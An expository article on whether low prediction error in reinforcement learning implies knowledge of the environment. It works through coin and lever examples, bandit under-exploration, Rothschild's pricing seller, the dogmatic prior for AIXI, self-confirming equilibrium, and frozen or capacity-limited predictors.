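# Whether low prediction error implies knowledge of the environment in reinforcement learning

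## Prediction error and knowledge in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, agents learn by acting. An agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or a factory controller, and its environment is everything outside it that its actions can affect. Many of these agents learn to predict what they will observe next. The accuracy of these predictions is an imperfect measure of how much an agent has learned about its environment, because the agent's own actions help determine what it has to predict. An agent may predict accurately because it understands how the environment works, or because it tends to stay where little happens.

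### The loop of action and observation

*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) describes the interaction between an agent and its environment in a general form. At each time step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation. The history is the record of all actions and observations so far. The agent chooses actions according to a policy, which assigns a probability to each action given the history. The environment determines the probability of each next observation given the history and the action just taken. The policy and the environment together determine which histories occur and how often, so the agent's data always depend on its own behaviour.

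One of their examples has two coins with unknown and unrelated biases. Each action tosses one of the coins, and the observation is heads or tails. If the agent begins by treating every bias as equally likely, then after h heads in n tosses of a coin, its probability of heads on that coin's next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Eight heads in ten tosses of the first coin give an estimate of 0.75. If the agent has never tossed the second coin, its estimate for that coin is still 0.5, and further tosses of the first coin would not change it. The two estimates form a small model of the environment, meaning an internal representation of what each action would lead to.

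### Measuring prediction error

For a numerical observation, prediction error is usually measured as the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. A forecast of 20 degrees on a day that reaches 23 has a squared error of 9. For probabilistic predictions, log loss is more common. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome, and it is measured in bits. A predictor that gives heads a probability of 0.8 has a log loss of 0.32 bits if the coin lands heads and 2.32 bits if it lands tails. A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.5 has a log loss of 1 bit either way.

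Some of this loss is unavoidable. If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, even a predictor with the right probability averages 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72 bits per toss. This is the irreducible error, the part due to chance in the environment. The predictor that gives one half averages 1 bit, and the other 0.28 bits are its excess error, which better knowledge of the coin would remove. The excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the predicted probabilities from the true ones, and it is zero only when the two agree. Squared error splits the same way. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, a prediction of 0.8 has an average squared error of 0.16, all of it irreducible, while a prediction of 0.5 has 0.25, of which 0.09 is excess.

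Kumar and colleagues use "prediction error" to mean only the excess, and they measure it against the best prediction possible from the agent's history, whereas the split above uses the true probabilities. By their measure, an agent that makes perfect use of very little data has no error. For example, the best available prediction before the first toss is one half, so an agent that predicts one half has no error even if the coin's true bias is 0.8. In what follows, irreducible error covers only chance in the environment, and any ignorance that more experience could remove counts as excess.

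### When the agent chooses its own data

In many prediction problems, the predictor has no influence over the data. Forecasting tomorrow's electricity price, another example from Kumar and colleagues, does not normally change the price. All forecasters therefore face the same days and the same irreducible error, so any difference in their average error is a difference in excess error. A forecaster cannot improve its score by skipping volatile weeks. In this setting, error is a fair test, at least of how well a forecaster predicts data like the test data.

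When a predictor's actions select its data, the irreducible error can differ between predictors. Suppose one coin is fair, with an irreducible error of 1 bit per toss, and another lands heads 99 times in 100, with an irreducible error of about 0.08 bits. An agent that knows both biases exactly but tosses only the fair coin averages 1 bit of error per toss. An agent that knows only the lopsided coin's bias, and tosses only that coin, averages about 0.08 bits, so it has the lower total error despite knowing less. Subtracting the irreducible error only makes the two agents tie at zero, because neither has any excess error on the tosses it makes, and the second agent's ignorance of the fair coin still isn't measured. The simplest example of this problem is an agent that always pulls the same lever.

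The standard terms for this distinction in reinforcement learning are on-policy and off-policy. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2012) distinguishes the target policy, which a prediction is about, from the behaviour policy, which generates the agent's actions. Learning is on-policy when the two are the same and off-policy when they differ. More loosely, an on-policy prediction is about what will follow from the actions the agent's policy takes, and an off-policy prediction is about what would follow from other actions.

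Off-policy learning depends on coverage, which is how much of the range of situations and actions the agent has experienced. To learn about a target policy from data alone, an agent must at least occasionally take every action that policy would take. A learning algorithm can compensate when the behaviour policy takes an action only one time in a hundred, by giving those occasions more weight. If the behaviour policy never takes the action, there is no data to reweight, and any prediction about it has to rest on prior assumptions or on generalization from other actions.

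On-policy accuracy is fairly easy to guarantee in theory. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) gives a short argument. An outside observer who tries to predict the whole stream of actions and observations is just predicting a sequence, and Bayesian sequence predictors have well-known error bounds. A Bayesian agent's predictions about its own future therefore converge on the truth with probability one, provided that the true environment is among its initial hypotheses. The argument works for any policy, including those that explore very little. *Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) states the limits of a closely related guarantee, that the agent's estimate of the reward from its own policy becomes correct in the long run. The agent's model of the environment need not converge to the truth, and its estimates for other policies may stay wrong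 indefinitely.

### Knowledge as a set of predictions

One line of research identifies an agent's knowledge with its predictions, and on this view prediction error bears directly on what the agent knows. In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) proposed that a robot could represent its knowledge of the world as a large collection of value functions, which many small learners acquire in parallel from a single stream of experience.

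A value function, in ordinary reinforcement learning, is the total future reward that an agent can expect from a given situation if it follows a given policy. Later rewards usually count for less: each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A general value function keeps this form and replaces the reward with any signal at all, such as the reading of a light sensor or the temperature of a motor. For a signal c and a policy π, its value in situation s is

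v(s) = E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + … | start in s, follow π],

where E stands for the expected value. If c is a bump sensor that will certainly read 0, 0, 1 and then 0 forever, and γ is 0.9, the value is 0.9² = 0.81.

The version in *Horde* lets the discount vary with the situation, so that a prediction can end when some event occurs, and allows for a final value at that point. It can therefore express ordinary facts, such as the time before a collision. To predict this, Sutton and colleagues used the policy "always drive forward", a signal of 1 at every step, and an end point at which the robot's infrared proximity sensor passed a threshold. The sum is then the number of steps to the obstacle. The robot learned to predict this number accurately even though it followed that policy only some of the time, as it cycled between driving forward, reversing and resting.

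The scheme is attractive partly because it includes a definition of truth. An approximate value function is accurate to the extent that its values match those of the function it approximates. Sutton and colleagues suggest measuring the match by expected squared error over "some distribution of state–action pairs", but they do not say which distribution. That choice is central to the problem of easy predictions, because a distribution limited to the state–action pairs the agent habitually visits gives no weight to errors on any others.

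White and colleagues implemented one such choice on a mobile robot in a pen two metres square. They combined 53 sensors, five simple policies (drive forward, reverse, rotate either way, stop) and three discount factors into 795 predictions, which the robot learned while moving largely at random. On average, the experimenters interrupted it about every five seconds, made it follow one of the five policies for five seconds, and compared the outcome with its prediction. This testing took up half of the robot's time. They divided the squared error by the variance of the outcome, so an error of one meant that a prediction explained none of the variation. Over 7.3 hours the average error fell below one. Where an outcome never varied, they set the error to one, so that even a perfect prediction of a constant counted as explaining nothing.

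Ring (2021), in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, written mostly around 2013, takes the idea much further. Ring hypothesizes that all knowledge reduces to predictions about one's own stream of sensations and actions. To know that my keys are in my pocket is to predict that if I put my hand in my pocket, I will feel them there. These predictions are about what could happen rather than what will, so I may know where my keys are all afternoon without reaching for them. This is a strong claim about knowledge in general, and Ring supports it mainly with a thought experiment in which hand-chosen predictions build up from touch and pixels to something like a floor plan. The conditional form of the predictions matters even if one does not accept the whole claim.

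A drawback of conditional predictions is that an agent can check them only by fulfilling the condition. *Introspective Agents* (2016) compares predictive knowledge to scientific knowledge in that the agent makes a prediction, carries out a procedure, observes the outcome and revises. An agent that never carries out the procedure can't correct its prediction this way, which is one reason the paper recommends that agents keep a measure of confidence alongside each prediction.

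### When a prediction counts as knowledge

Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, noticed that researchers in this tradition called predictions knowledge without stating what conditions a prediction must meet to count as knowledge. They started from the traditional philosophical analysis of knowledge as justified true belief, set belief aside, and asked what truth and justification would be for a general value function. Truth is easier to define than justification. A prediction is true to the extent that it matches the discounted sum the agent goes on to observe. Justification is meant to exclude luck. A predictor that outputs random numbers will occasionally be exactly right, but nobody would credit it with knowledge then.

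Kearney and Pilarski argue that accuracy over a long run is not enough to justify a prediction and make it knowledge. They use an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a driver passes through a district full of barn façades, painted fronts with nothing behind them, and happens to look at the one real barn. The driver's belief that it is a barn is true, and the same eyesight would be reliable in most other districts, so whether the driver is reliable depends on which barns we count. A prediction may likewise be accurate over one set of situations and not over another, and they argue that nothing in the world privileges one set over the rest. Testing the prediction in every possible situation would avoid the problem, but this is infeasible for a real robot.

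Their own example uses recordings from a robotic arm under human control. Two predictors estimated the discounted future angle of the elbow over roughly two and a half seconds, and differed only in how they represented the arm's state. One predictor's estimates rose and fell before the angle did. The other's merely tracked the current angle, yet had lower error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial. If accuracy were the only criterion, the predictor that didn't anticipate changes in the angle would be the better candidate for knowledge.

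This example compares only two predictors on one task, and the judgment that one of them "really" predicts is based on inspecting the curves, not on showing that a controller does better with it. Still, it suggests that the problem isn't limited to agents that choose their own data. A human moved the arm, and neither predictor affected what happened, yet low error may have shown only that a signal changed slowly. Kearney, Koop and Pilarski later extended the argument in *What's a good prediction?* (2020), partly through an experiment on predicting touch in the game Minecraft, and proposed judging a prediction by whether the features it relies on are relevant to it.

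### A working definition

From here on, knowledge of the environment means the ability to predict what would follow from the actions available to the agent, including those it does not take. This is close to Ring's view that knowledge concerns possible futures. Such knowledge is a matter of degree, and no agent in a rich environment has all of it.

One of several alternatives to this definition is weaker and requires only that the agent accurately predict what it will in fact encounter. This has some merit, because an agent with limited memory cannot learn everything, and Kumar and colleagues argue that it benefits from retaining information only so far as the information helps with later decisions. A robot that will never enter the cellar is no worse off for knowing nothing about it. Under the weaker definition, however, an agent with no excess error on its own path has all the knowledge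 there is to have, so low error implies knowledge more or less by definition.

Leike proposes an intermediate standard called exploration potential, which measures how far the agent's estimates are off for the policies that would be best in each environment it still considers possible. Consider three slot machines with average payouts of 0.6, 0.5 and −1. A pull of the third yields as much information as a pull of either of the others, but an agent trying to maximize reward doesn't need a precise estimate of a machine that is clearly bad. By this standard, the agent needs to know about the actions it does not take, but only those that might be worth taking.

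Other researchers look inside the agent. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied an agent trained to play the survival game Crafter without an explicit model of the environment. They altered one feature of a situation at a time and recorded how the agent's estimate of future reward changed. They conclude from these changes that the estimate had come to contain a world model. Their method can test situations that the agent did not encounter, which on-policy error cannot do. But the estimate is of total reward under the agent's current policy. Even if it responds sensibly to a change in the inventory, it does not by itself predict what would happen if the agent took a different action.

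The main reason to prefer the stronger definition is that an agent has to choose between policies. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes how an agent can wrongly believe that another policy is worse than its own and so never follow it. The agent then never learns that the other policy is much better, even though its predictions about its own policy remain correct.

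## An agent that always takes the same action

An agent has two actions, "stay" and "press". Staying always yields the observation 0. Pressing a lever yields 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, where p is either 0.1 or 0.9. The agent knows all this from the start and treats the two values of p as equally likely. It lacks only the one bit of information that would tell it the true value of p.

### Zero error and one bit of ignorance

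If the agent always stays, it predicts 0 at every step and is always right, so its log loss is zero from the beginning. But it learns nothing about p, because staying always produces a 0, whether p is 0.1 or 0.9. Bayes' rule therefore leaves its beliefs about p unchanged, and after a million steps it still lacks the same bit of information about p.

An agent that always presses has a harder time. Before the first press it gives 1 a probability of one half, which costs it 1 bit of log loss whatever happens. Of that bit, 0.469 is irreducible, because even an agent that knew p would average

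−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.469 bits per press.

The other 0.531 bits are excess error, which equals the amount the agent learns from the press. If it sees a 1, for example, it raises its probability for p = 0.9 from 0.5 to 0.9, and its uncertainty about p falls from 1 bit to 0.469 bits. The second press has an expected excess error of 0.211 bits and leaves an average uncertainty of 0.258 bits. Each 1 multiplies the odds in favour of p = 0.9 by nine and each 0 divides them by nine, so once the agent has seen three more 1s than 0s, the odds are 729 to 1.

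For a Bayesian agent scored by log loss, expected excess error and expected information gain are equal at every step. The pressing agent's excess error over its whole life therefore adds up, on average, to exactly 1 bit, which is the amount of information it lacked at the start. Its irreducible error of 0.469 bits per step continues forever, because the agent cannot tell from p how the next press will turn out.

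As with the two coins in the previous section, the agent that knows less has the lower total error, and in the long run both agents have zero excess error. Summed from the start, the staying agent's excess error is 1 bit lower, because the other agent predicted badly while it was learning. Even a false belief about the lever would not hurt the staying agent's score. An agent that starts out 99% sure that p is 0.1, when it is really 0.9, also predicts perfectly for as long as it stays.

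### Testing the agents on random actions

The difference appears when something other than the agent's policy picks the actions. Suppose a fair coin flip determines whether each action is "stay" or "press", and the agents predict with their learning switched off. Both predict correctly when the action is "stay". When it is "press", the agent that has always stayed still gives 1 a probability of one half, so its excess error is 0.531 bits, whichever value p has. Since half the steps are presses, its average excess error is about 0.27 bits per step.

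| | Has always stayed | Has pressed many times |
|---|---|---|
| Total error on its own actions (bits a step) | 0 | 0.469 |
| Excess error on its own actions (bits a step) | 0 | about 0 |
| Uncertainty about p (bits) | 1 | about 0 |
| Excess error on random actions (bits a step) | 0.27 | about 0 |

The test detects false confidence as well as ignorance. The agent that is wrongly 99% sure that p = 0.1 assigns a probability of only 0.108 to the outcome 1, and its excess error is about 2.4 bits per press.

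Learning has to be off during the test because the staying agent would otherwise catch up within a few presses. Its total excess error would then be about 1 bit however long the test ran, so the average per step would shrink towards zero as the test got longer. In larger environments, what such a test can establish also depends on how much of the environment it covers.

### Why a short-sighted agent never presses

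Rewards can give an agent a reason to always stay. Suppose staying gives a reward of 0.6, and pressing gives a reward equal to what the agent observes, 0 or 1. A short-sighted agent, which maximizes only its expected reward on the next step, stays because its expected reward from pressing is 0.5, the average of 0.1 and 0.9. Staying does not change its beliefs, so it makes the same choice at every step.

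If p is 0.1, always taking the same action is the right policy. If p is 0.9, the agent earns 0.3 less per step than it could, a loss of one third. The loss doesn't show up in its prediction error, which is zero because the agent predicts a reward of 0.6 and receives 0.6 at every step.

*Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) makes this point about decision rules that depend only on the agent's current beliefs. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among "arms" whose average rewards it may not know. Suppose one arm gives a known, fixed reward and the other an uncertain one. Once an agent following such a rule picks the fixed arm, its beliefs stop changing, so it never tries the other arm again.

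An agent can keep choosing a worse action even after it has tried every action. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes a classic example in which an agent samples each of two arms once and then always pulls the arm with the higher average. The better arm happens to give a reward of 0 on its one trial, and the worse arm gives 1. The better arm's average then stays at 0, while the worse arm's average can fall but always stays above 0. The agent therefore pulls the worse arm forever, and its estimate of that arm becomes more and more accurate. According to the same paper, a 2025 analysis found that agents that never explore deliberately typically have some chance of this kind of failure.

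### How much patience it takes

A patient agent has a reason to press, because a good result would improve all its later choices. Let γ be its discount factor. Staying for ever is worth 0.6/(1 − γ). A simple alternative is to press once, keep pressing if the result is 1, and go back to staying if it is 0. The first press pays 0.5 on average. After a 1, further presses pay 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 on average, and after a 0 the agent collects 0.6 a step. The two results are equally likely, so this plan is worth

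0.5 + 0.71γ/(1 − γ),

which is more than staying is worth when γ is above 0.1/0.21, or about 0.476. The best possible plan also lets the agent change its mind later, and it brings the threshold down slightly, to about 0.467. That is very little patience. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 counts a reward two steps away at a quarter of its value, and it would still press.

A patient agent can still fail to learn the truth. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to press until the 0s outnumber the 1s and then stay forever. If p is really 0.9, the agent eventually stops pressing with probability 1/9, most often because the first press yields a 0. It then believes with 90% confidence that the lever is bad. Its error on its own actions is again zero, but on random actions its excess error would be about 1.8 bits per press, more than three times that of the agent that never pressed.

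With γ = 0.99, the agent gives up only once it has seen two more 0s than 1s, and the chance that it abandons a good lever falls to 1/81. Raising γ further lowers this chance, but it stays above zero for any γ below 1.

### Rothschild's seller

Economists have known about this since the 1970s. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who does not know how demand depends on price. The seller can charge one of a few prices and learns only whether each customer buys. Each price is like an arm of a bandit, and the seller has to weigh what it earns now against what it could learn. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, describe Rothschild as asking whether a seller who follows the optimal policy is certain to end up with complete information about demand. It is not, because the seller can settle on the wrong price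 permanently while its sales forecasts at that price become as good as they can be.

This seller has considered the value of further experiments and correctly concluded, given its beliefs, that they cost more than they are worth. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey, describes how later researchers extended the result to more arms and other reward distributions, and notes that the result depends on discounting. In 1981, Kelly proved that learning is complete under the corresponding rule for an agent that does not discount.

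In another example, from Harrison and colleagues, a seller fails to learn even though its observations keep varying. The chance that a customer buys at price x is either 1.4 − 0.9x or 0.8 − 0.3x, and the seller does not know which. Both lines give a 50% chance at a price of 1. Suppose the seller gives the second line a probability of two thirds and cares only about the next sale. It then expects a chance of 1 − 0.5x, so it charges 1 to maximize its expected revenue. Sales at that price don't help it learn which line is right, so it keeps charging 1 forever, although the best price is about 0.78 on the first line and 1.33 on the second.

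Unlike the agent that always stays, this seller faces an irreducible error of 1 bit per customer, the maximum for a yes-or-no outcome. Its excess error is still zero, and it learns just as little. Similarly, adaptive controllers can settle on wrong parameters when a fixed control rule produces data that isn't enough to identify the right ones.

Harrison and colleagues show that short-sighted pricing can drift towards the uninformative price, and often does, even when the seller's belief doesn't start at exactly two thirds. They also found two modifications to the short-sighted rule that remedy this. With either one, the expected loss relative to a seller who knows the demand curve stays below a fixed limit, no matter how many customers arrive.

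### Learning the value of one's own policy

All of these agents end up predicting the results of their own behaviour correctly, as Bayesian agents generally do when the true environment is among their initial hypotheses. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike proves that their estimates of their own future reward become correct as well. Let μ be the true environment and ξ the agent's mixture, which averages the environments that the agent considers possible, weighted by its beliefs. For a policy π, let V(π, μ) be the expected discounted reward from following π in the true environment, and V(π, ξ) the agent's estimate of it. If the agent follows π and its prior gives μ any positive probability, then

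V(π, ξ) − V(π, μ) → 0

with probability one.

The proof starts from the fact that the agent's predictions converge. They converge because, if μ has prior probability w, the mixture gives every history at least w times the probability that μ gives it. Since rewards are bounded, forecasts that are almost the same lead to values that are almost the same.

Both steps concern only the histories that π produces, so the guarantee does not cover actions the agent does not take. The staying agent satisfies the theorem from its first step because it correctly values staying at 0.6 a step. Its estimate for pressing remains 0.5, although the true value is 0.1 or 0.9.

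An agent can sometimes learn about an action without taking it, because the results of one action can provide information about another. If an agent that stayed could see a warning light on the lever, and the light's behaviour depended on p, the agent could learn p just by staying. The example excludes such connections by design. Most real environments have some, and how much an agent can learn from them depends on its prior assumptions.

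### The dogmatic prior

In the lever example, a fairly patient agent tries the lever. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that with a sufficiently bad prior, even a very patient agent may never try anything new. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that treats every computable environment as possible and maximizes its expected discounted reward. They scale values to lie between 0 and 1, the same range as rewards.

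The construction starts from any computable policy, such as "always stay", and any ordinary mixture ξ. Leike and Hutter define a second environment, ν, that produces the same observations and rewards as ξ for as long as the agent follows the policy. At the first deviation, ν sends the agent to what they call hell, where the reward is 0 for ever. They then combine the two into a new prior,

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

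where ε is a small positive number. The agent's relative confidence in ν is 1/(1 + ε), which is about 91% if ε is 0.1.

While the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything that happens, so no observation can favor one over the other, and the 91% never changes.

If the agent deviates from the policy, it will get 0 from then on if ν is right and at most 1 if ξ is right. Deviating therefore has an expected value of at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.09. Following the policy has the same value under ν and ξ, so it is the only optimal action as long as that value is above ε. The agent deviates only when it expects almost nothing from following the policy.

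With such a prior, AIXI can get stuck on any bandit arm that has a nonzero expected reward. It can also do worse than chance. If the task is to predict a sequence of bits and the favoured policy gets only every third bit right, AIXI will get a third of them right, while random guessing would get half.

A probability much lower than 91% is enough to deter the agent from pressing the lever. If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that pressing will end all future reward, then pressing is worth at most 0.5, and the agent stays. Patience does not help, since the threatened loss is also permanent. Extreme short-sightedness sometimes helps. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict sequences if it looks only one step ahead, because it then ignores any threat about the distant future.

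Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the dogmatic prior is unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory criterion for a natural prior. AIXI's prior depends on the choice of a universal computer, so one possible criterion is that this computer can run an ordinary computer's programs with little translation. The computer that gives the dogmatic prior meets this criterion fairly easily, since the translation takes about ten bits when ε is one in a thousand.

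In ergodic Markov decision processes, roughly environments in which no mistake is permanent, however, a Bayesian agent whose planning horizon grows without bound approaches the best possible value. Extra exploration can also overcome a bad prior, but it requires the agent to take actions it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. That is hard to recommend, because the agent's beliefs might be correct.

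### Self-confirming equilibrium

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines an equilibrium in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about how the others play, and those beliefs are correct along the path that play actually takes. Beliefs about what would happen off that path can be wrong, because nobody acts in a way that would disprove them. A Nash equilibrium requires those beliefs to be correct too.

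The short-sighted agent that stays is in a self-confirming equilibrium with nature as the other player. Staying is the best response given its beliefs, since 0.6 is more than 0.5, and its beliefs about staying are correct. If p is 0.9, an agent with correct beliefs about both actions would press, so the equilibrium is not a Nash equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, give a tax policy example that simplifies a model by Alesina and Angeletos. A government chooses high or low redistribution, and citizens then decide whether to invest. Under high redistribution, investing does not pay, so nobody invests, and the government's payoff is 1.5. The government believes that nobody would invest under low redistribution either, which would give it a payoff of 1. In fact, people would invest, and its payoff would be 2. So it keeps redistribution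 high and correctly predicts that nobody will invest.

Excessive optimism tends to correct itself. A government that is too optimistic about a new policy will try it and see the results, but one that is too pessimistic gets no new data. Fudenberg and Levine measured this difference by simulating a choice between a known arm with a reward of 0 and an unknown arm with a reward of 1 or −1. In one case, the unknown arm's average reward was 0.5 but the agent's initial estimate was −0.5, and the agent never tried it, even with a discount factor of 0.9. In another, the average was 0.9 and the initial estimate was −0.2. With the same discount factor, the agent spent 96.5% of its discounted time on the unknown arm, which was the better one.

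People in laboratory experiments also seem to lose money this way. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Fudenberg and Levine distinguish knowing losses, which players could work out from what they have observed, from unknowing losses, which they could discover only by trying something else. The proposers' unknowing losses were three to five times as large as the responders' knowing losses from rejecting low offers. When p is 0.9, the lever agent loses 0.3 a step, and this loss is entirely unknowing.

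Occasional experiments do not always solve the problem. In another of their examples, an international agency has two countries grant monopolies to foreign investors. Now and then one country refuses, the investor moves everything to the other, and the country that refused gets nothing. In the agency's data, average welfare is 3.3 per country with a monopoly and 0 without. If both countries refused at once, the investor would stay in both, and welfare would be 4 per country. The agency has seen one country refuse at a time, but it has never seen both refuse together, which would reveal its mistake.

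### Actions the agent will never take

One could argue that an agent that always stays doesn't need to know about the lever, just as the robot in the previous section didn't need to know about a cellar it would never enter. Whether this is right depends on why the agent will never press the lever.

Let staying pay s instead of 0.6. An agent that knew p would press only when p was above s. Compared with acting on the initial beliefs, knowing p is worth

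½ max(0.9, s) + ½ max(0.1, s) − max(0.5, s)

per step. If s is 0.95, this comes to zero, because staying is better than pressing for both values of p. The reply then succeeds, and the agent can safely ignore the lever. Exploration potential, Leike's measure from the previous section, disregards clearly bad slot machines on the same grounds.

If s is 0.6, knowing p would raise the agent's expected reward by 0.15 per step, and it is circular to reply that the agent's ignorance is harmless because it will never press. The agent never presses because, without knowing p, it expects only 0.5 from pressing. Its never pressing is therefore a result of its ignorance and can't show that the ignorance is harmless.

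An action can be worth taking for the information it provides, even if its reward alone never justifies taking it. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* gives an example with 100 arms, where the first arm never has the best reward but is the quickest way to learn a hidden parameter of the problem. Many bandit algorithms ignore this arm because they choose based only on each arm's expected reward.

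The reward for staying can also change. If it drops from 0.95 to 0.6, the bit of information that was worthless becomes valuable, and the agent can't get it from its long record of perfect predictions. Fudenberg and Levine similarly argue that in economic policy, periodic changes of regime are a reason to keep experimenting indefinitely.

An agent can know what an action would do without trying it. In the tax example, a government that knew what investors stood to gain could have worked out how they would respond to lower redistribution without lowering it. Fudenberg and Levine conclude that there is no substitute for understanding causes. Likewise, an agent with a good enough diagram of the lever's mechanism could know p without pressing it, and would have no excess error on random actions.

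## An agent that stops learning

The agent that always stayed was still learning. It updated its beliefs at every step, but its observations gave it no reason to change them. By contrast, developers typically train an agent, stop its learning, and then deploy it with a fixed policy, according to *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025). What we can infer about such an agent's knowledge from its error depends on which part of the agent has stopped learning and whether its observations keep changing.

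### Freezing the predictor or the policy

A frozen predictor keeps the same parameters whatever the agent observes. Suppose an agent predicts a room's temperature, and its predictor is frozen at 20 degrees. If the room stays at 20 degrees, the error stays at zero. If the room warms by 0.1 degrees a day, the squared error is 9 after 30 days and 36 after 60. A predictor that keeps learning, by moving halfway towards each day's reading, would settle at 0.2 degrees behind the room's temperature, with a squared error of 0.04.

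The other possibility is that the policy is frozen while the predictor keeps learning. In an unchanging environment, a fixed policy usually produces observations with a stable pattern, and a predictor with enough capacity converges on the best prediction of that pattern. Further updates then change little, so learning has effectively stopped. The excess error is close to zero, but only for the actions the policy takes. If the environment drifts, the predictor has to keep adjusting, and the error stays low only if it adjusts faster than the environment changes.

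One formal definition of when an agent stops learning is based on its behaviour. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) describes a learning agent as one that searches through a set of fixed behaviours. As *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) explains, the agent stops learning if it eventually adopts one of those behaviours permanently. Its predictions could still be improving at that point. Continual reinforcement learning is defined as the setting in which the best agents never stop searching.

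A frozen predictor can also become inaccurate because the agent moves somewhere new. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a simulated car that relies on a learned world model. When the car enters a slippery zone, it travels farther at each step than the model predicts, and the prediction error rises sharply. The paper's method treats this rise as a warning and lowers its estimate of how safe the car is. The paper contrasts this with checking whether an agent's value estimates are consistent with one another, which may not reveal an error in the world model. However, the warning depends on the car's route. If the car had stayed on dry road, the prediction error would have remained low even though the model was just as wrong about the slippery zone.

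Drift can also make an agent's knowledge outdated without affecting its error. In their 2023 monograph, Kumar and colleagues vary their two-coin example so that each coin may be replaced before every toss by one with an unrelated bias. If the chance of replacement is 1% per step and an agent that knows both biases starts tossing only the first coin, then after 69 steps there is an even chance that the second coin has been replaced. Replacing the second coin doesn't affect the agent's prediction error, because that error comes entirely from the first coin.

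Letting a predictor learn again can fix some of these problems. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) removed one region of an environment from a world model's training data and then gave the agent goals inside that region. Models that kept updating did better than both frozen models and models that updated on mismatched outcomes. Updating did not give the same advantage to models trained on the full data. Lower prediction loss on the data the agent collected also did not consistently improve its success at the tasks, so a predictor that is still learning can get better at prediction without making the agent more capable.

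### The big world hypothesis

An unchanging environment can seem to change if the agent is too small to represent all of it. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis is that for many problems the world is far larger than the agent. *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), a talk summary from the Canadian institute Amii, puts the difference at multiple orders of magnitude. If the hypothesis holds, the agent in such problems could not represent the best policy even with infinite data.

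In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton defends the hypothesis by pointing out that the world contains many other agents, so any agent has to rely on severe approximations. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in, so the agent has to keep learning as it moves around. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) gives a related reason. An agent is part of its environment, so a complete model of the environment would have to include a model of the agent as big as the agent itself.

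Kumar and colleagues illustrate the idea with electricity prices that follow a different pattern in each of two seasons. A large agent learns both patterns and can then stop learning, but an agent with room for only one has to relearn each pattern when its season returns.

Suppose the price is 0 in one season and 10 in the other, and the small agent stores a single number. If it freezes that number at 5, its squared error is 25 every day. If it instead moves the number halfway towards the latest price each day, its squared error is about 100 on the first day of a season, then 25, then 6.25, and so on, for a total of about 133 per season, or 1.5 a day over a 90-day season. Continuing to learn is better than freezing at 5 whenever the seasons last six days or more. The large agent has no error, whether or not it is still learning.

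The small agent can have low error without having accumulated much knowledge. Late in one season it predicts the price almost perfectly, but it has forgotten the other season's price, no matter how many times it learned that price before. Its predictions stay accurate for its current circumstances because it keeps learning.

### Measuring the cost of stopping

Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, propose an error measure for agents with limited capacity. The environment produces a stream of observations X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on. The agent keeps an internal state U, which it updates after each observation using only the old state and the new observation. If Hₜ is the full history up to time t, the agent's error is

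L = lim sup E[(1/T) Σ D(P(Xₜ₊₁ | Hₜ) ‖ P(Xₜ₊₁ | Uₜ))],

where the sum covers the first T steps, the limit is for ever larger T, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. (The "lim sup" allows for averages that never settle, by taking the highest level they keep returning to.) As in the 2023 monograph, the benchmark is the best prediction possible from the history. Each term compares it with the best prediction from what the agent has retained. The capacity limit is that the state can hold at most a fixed amount of information about the history.

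In this setting, the agent only predicts, and the probabilities for the next observation depend on past observations but not on actions. Prediction error is therefore a fair test of the agent's knowledge of the environment, as it is when forecasting electricity prices. If the stream of observations is complex, an agent with low error must have retained much of the information that helps predict it.

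Kumar and colleagues call an environment non-stationary with respect to an agent if new observations never stop providing information about the future that the agent's state lacks. By this definition, a stream with fixed statistics can be non-stationary for a small agent and stationary for a large one. They write the error as the sum of two parts. Forgetting is useful information that the agent drops from its state, and implasticity is useful information in a new observation that the agent fails to take in. An agent whose state never changes forgets nothing, so all of its continuing error is implasticity. This error cannot be zero if the environment is non-stationary with respect to the agent.

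Stopping is not always a mistake. Kumar and colleagues point out that in some non-stationary environments, every part of the history is equally informative about the future. An agent whose memory is full then gains nothing by replacing old information with new.

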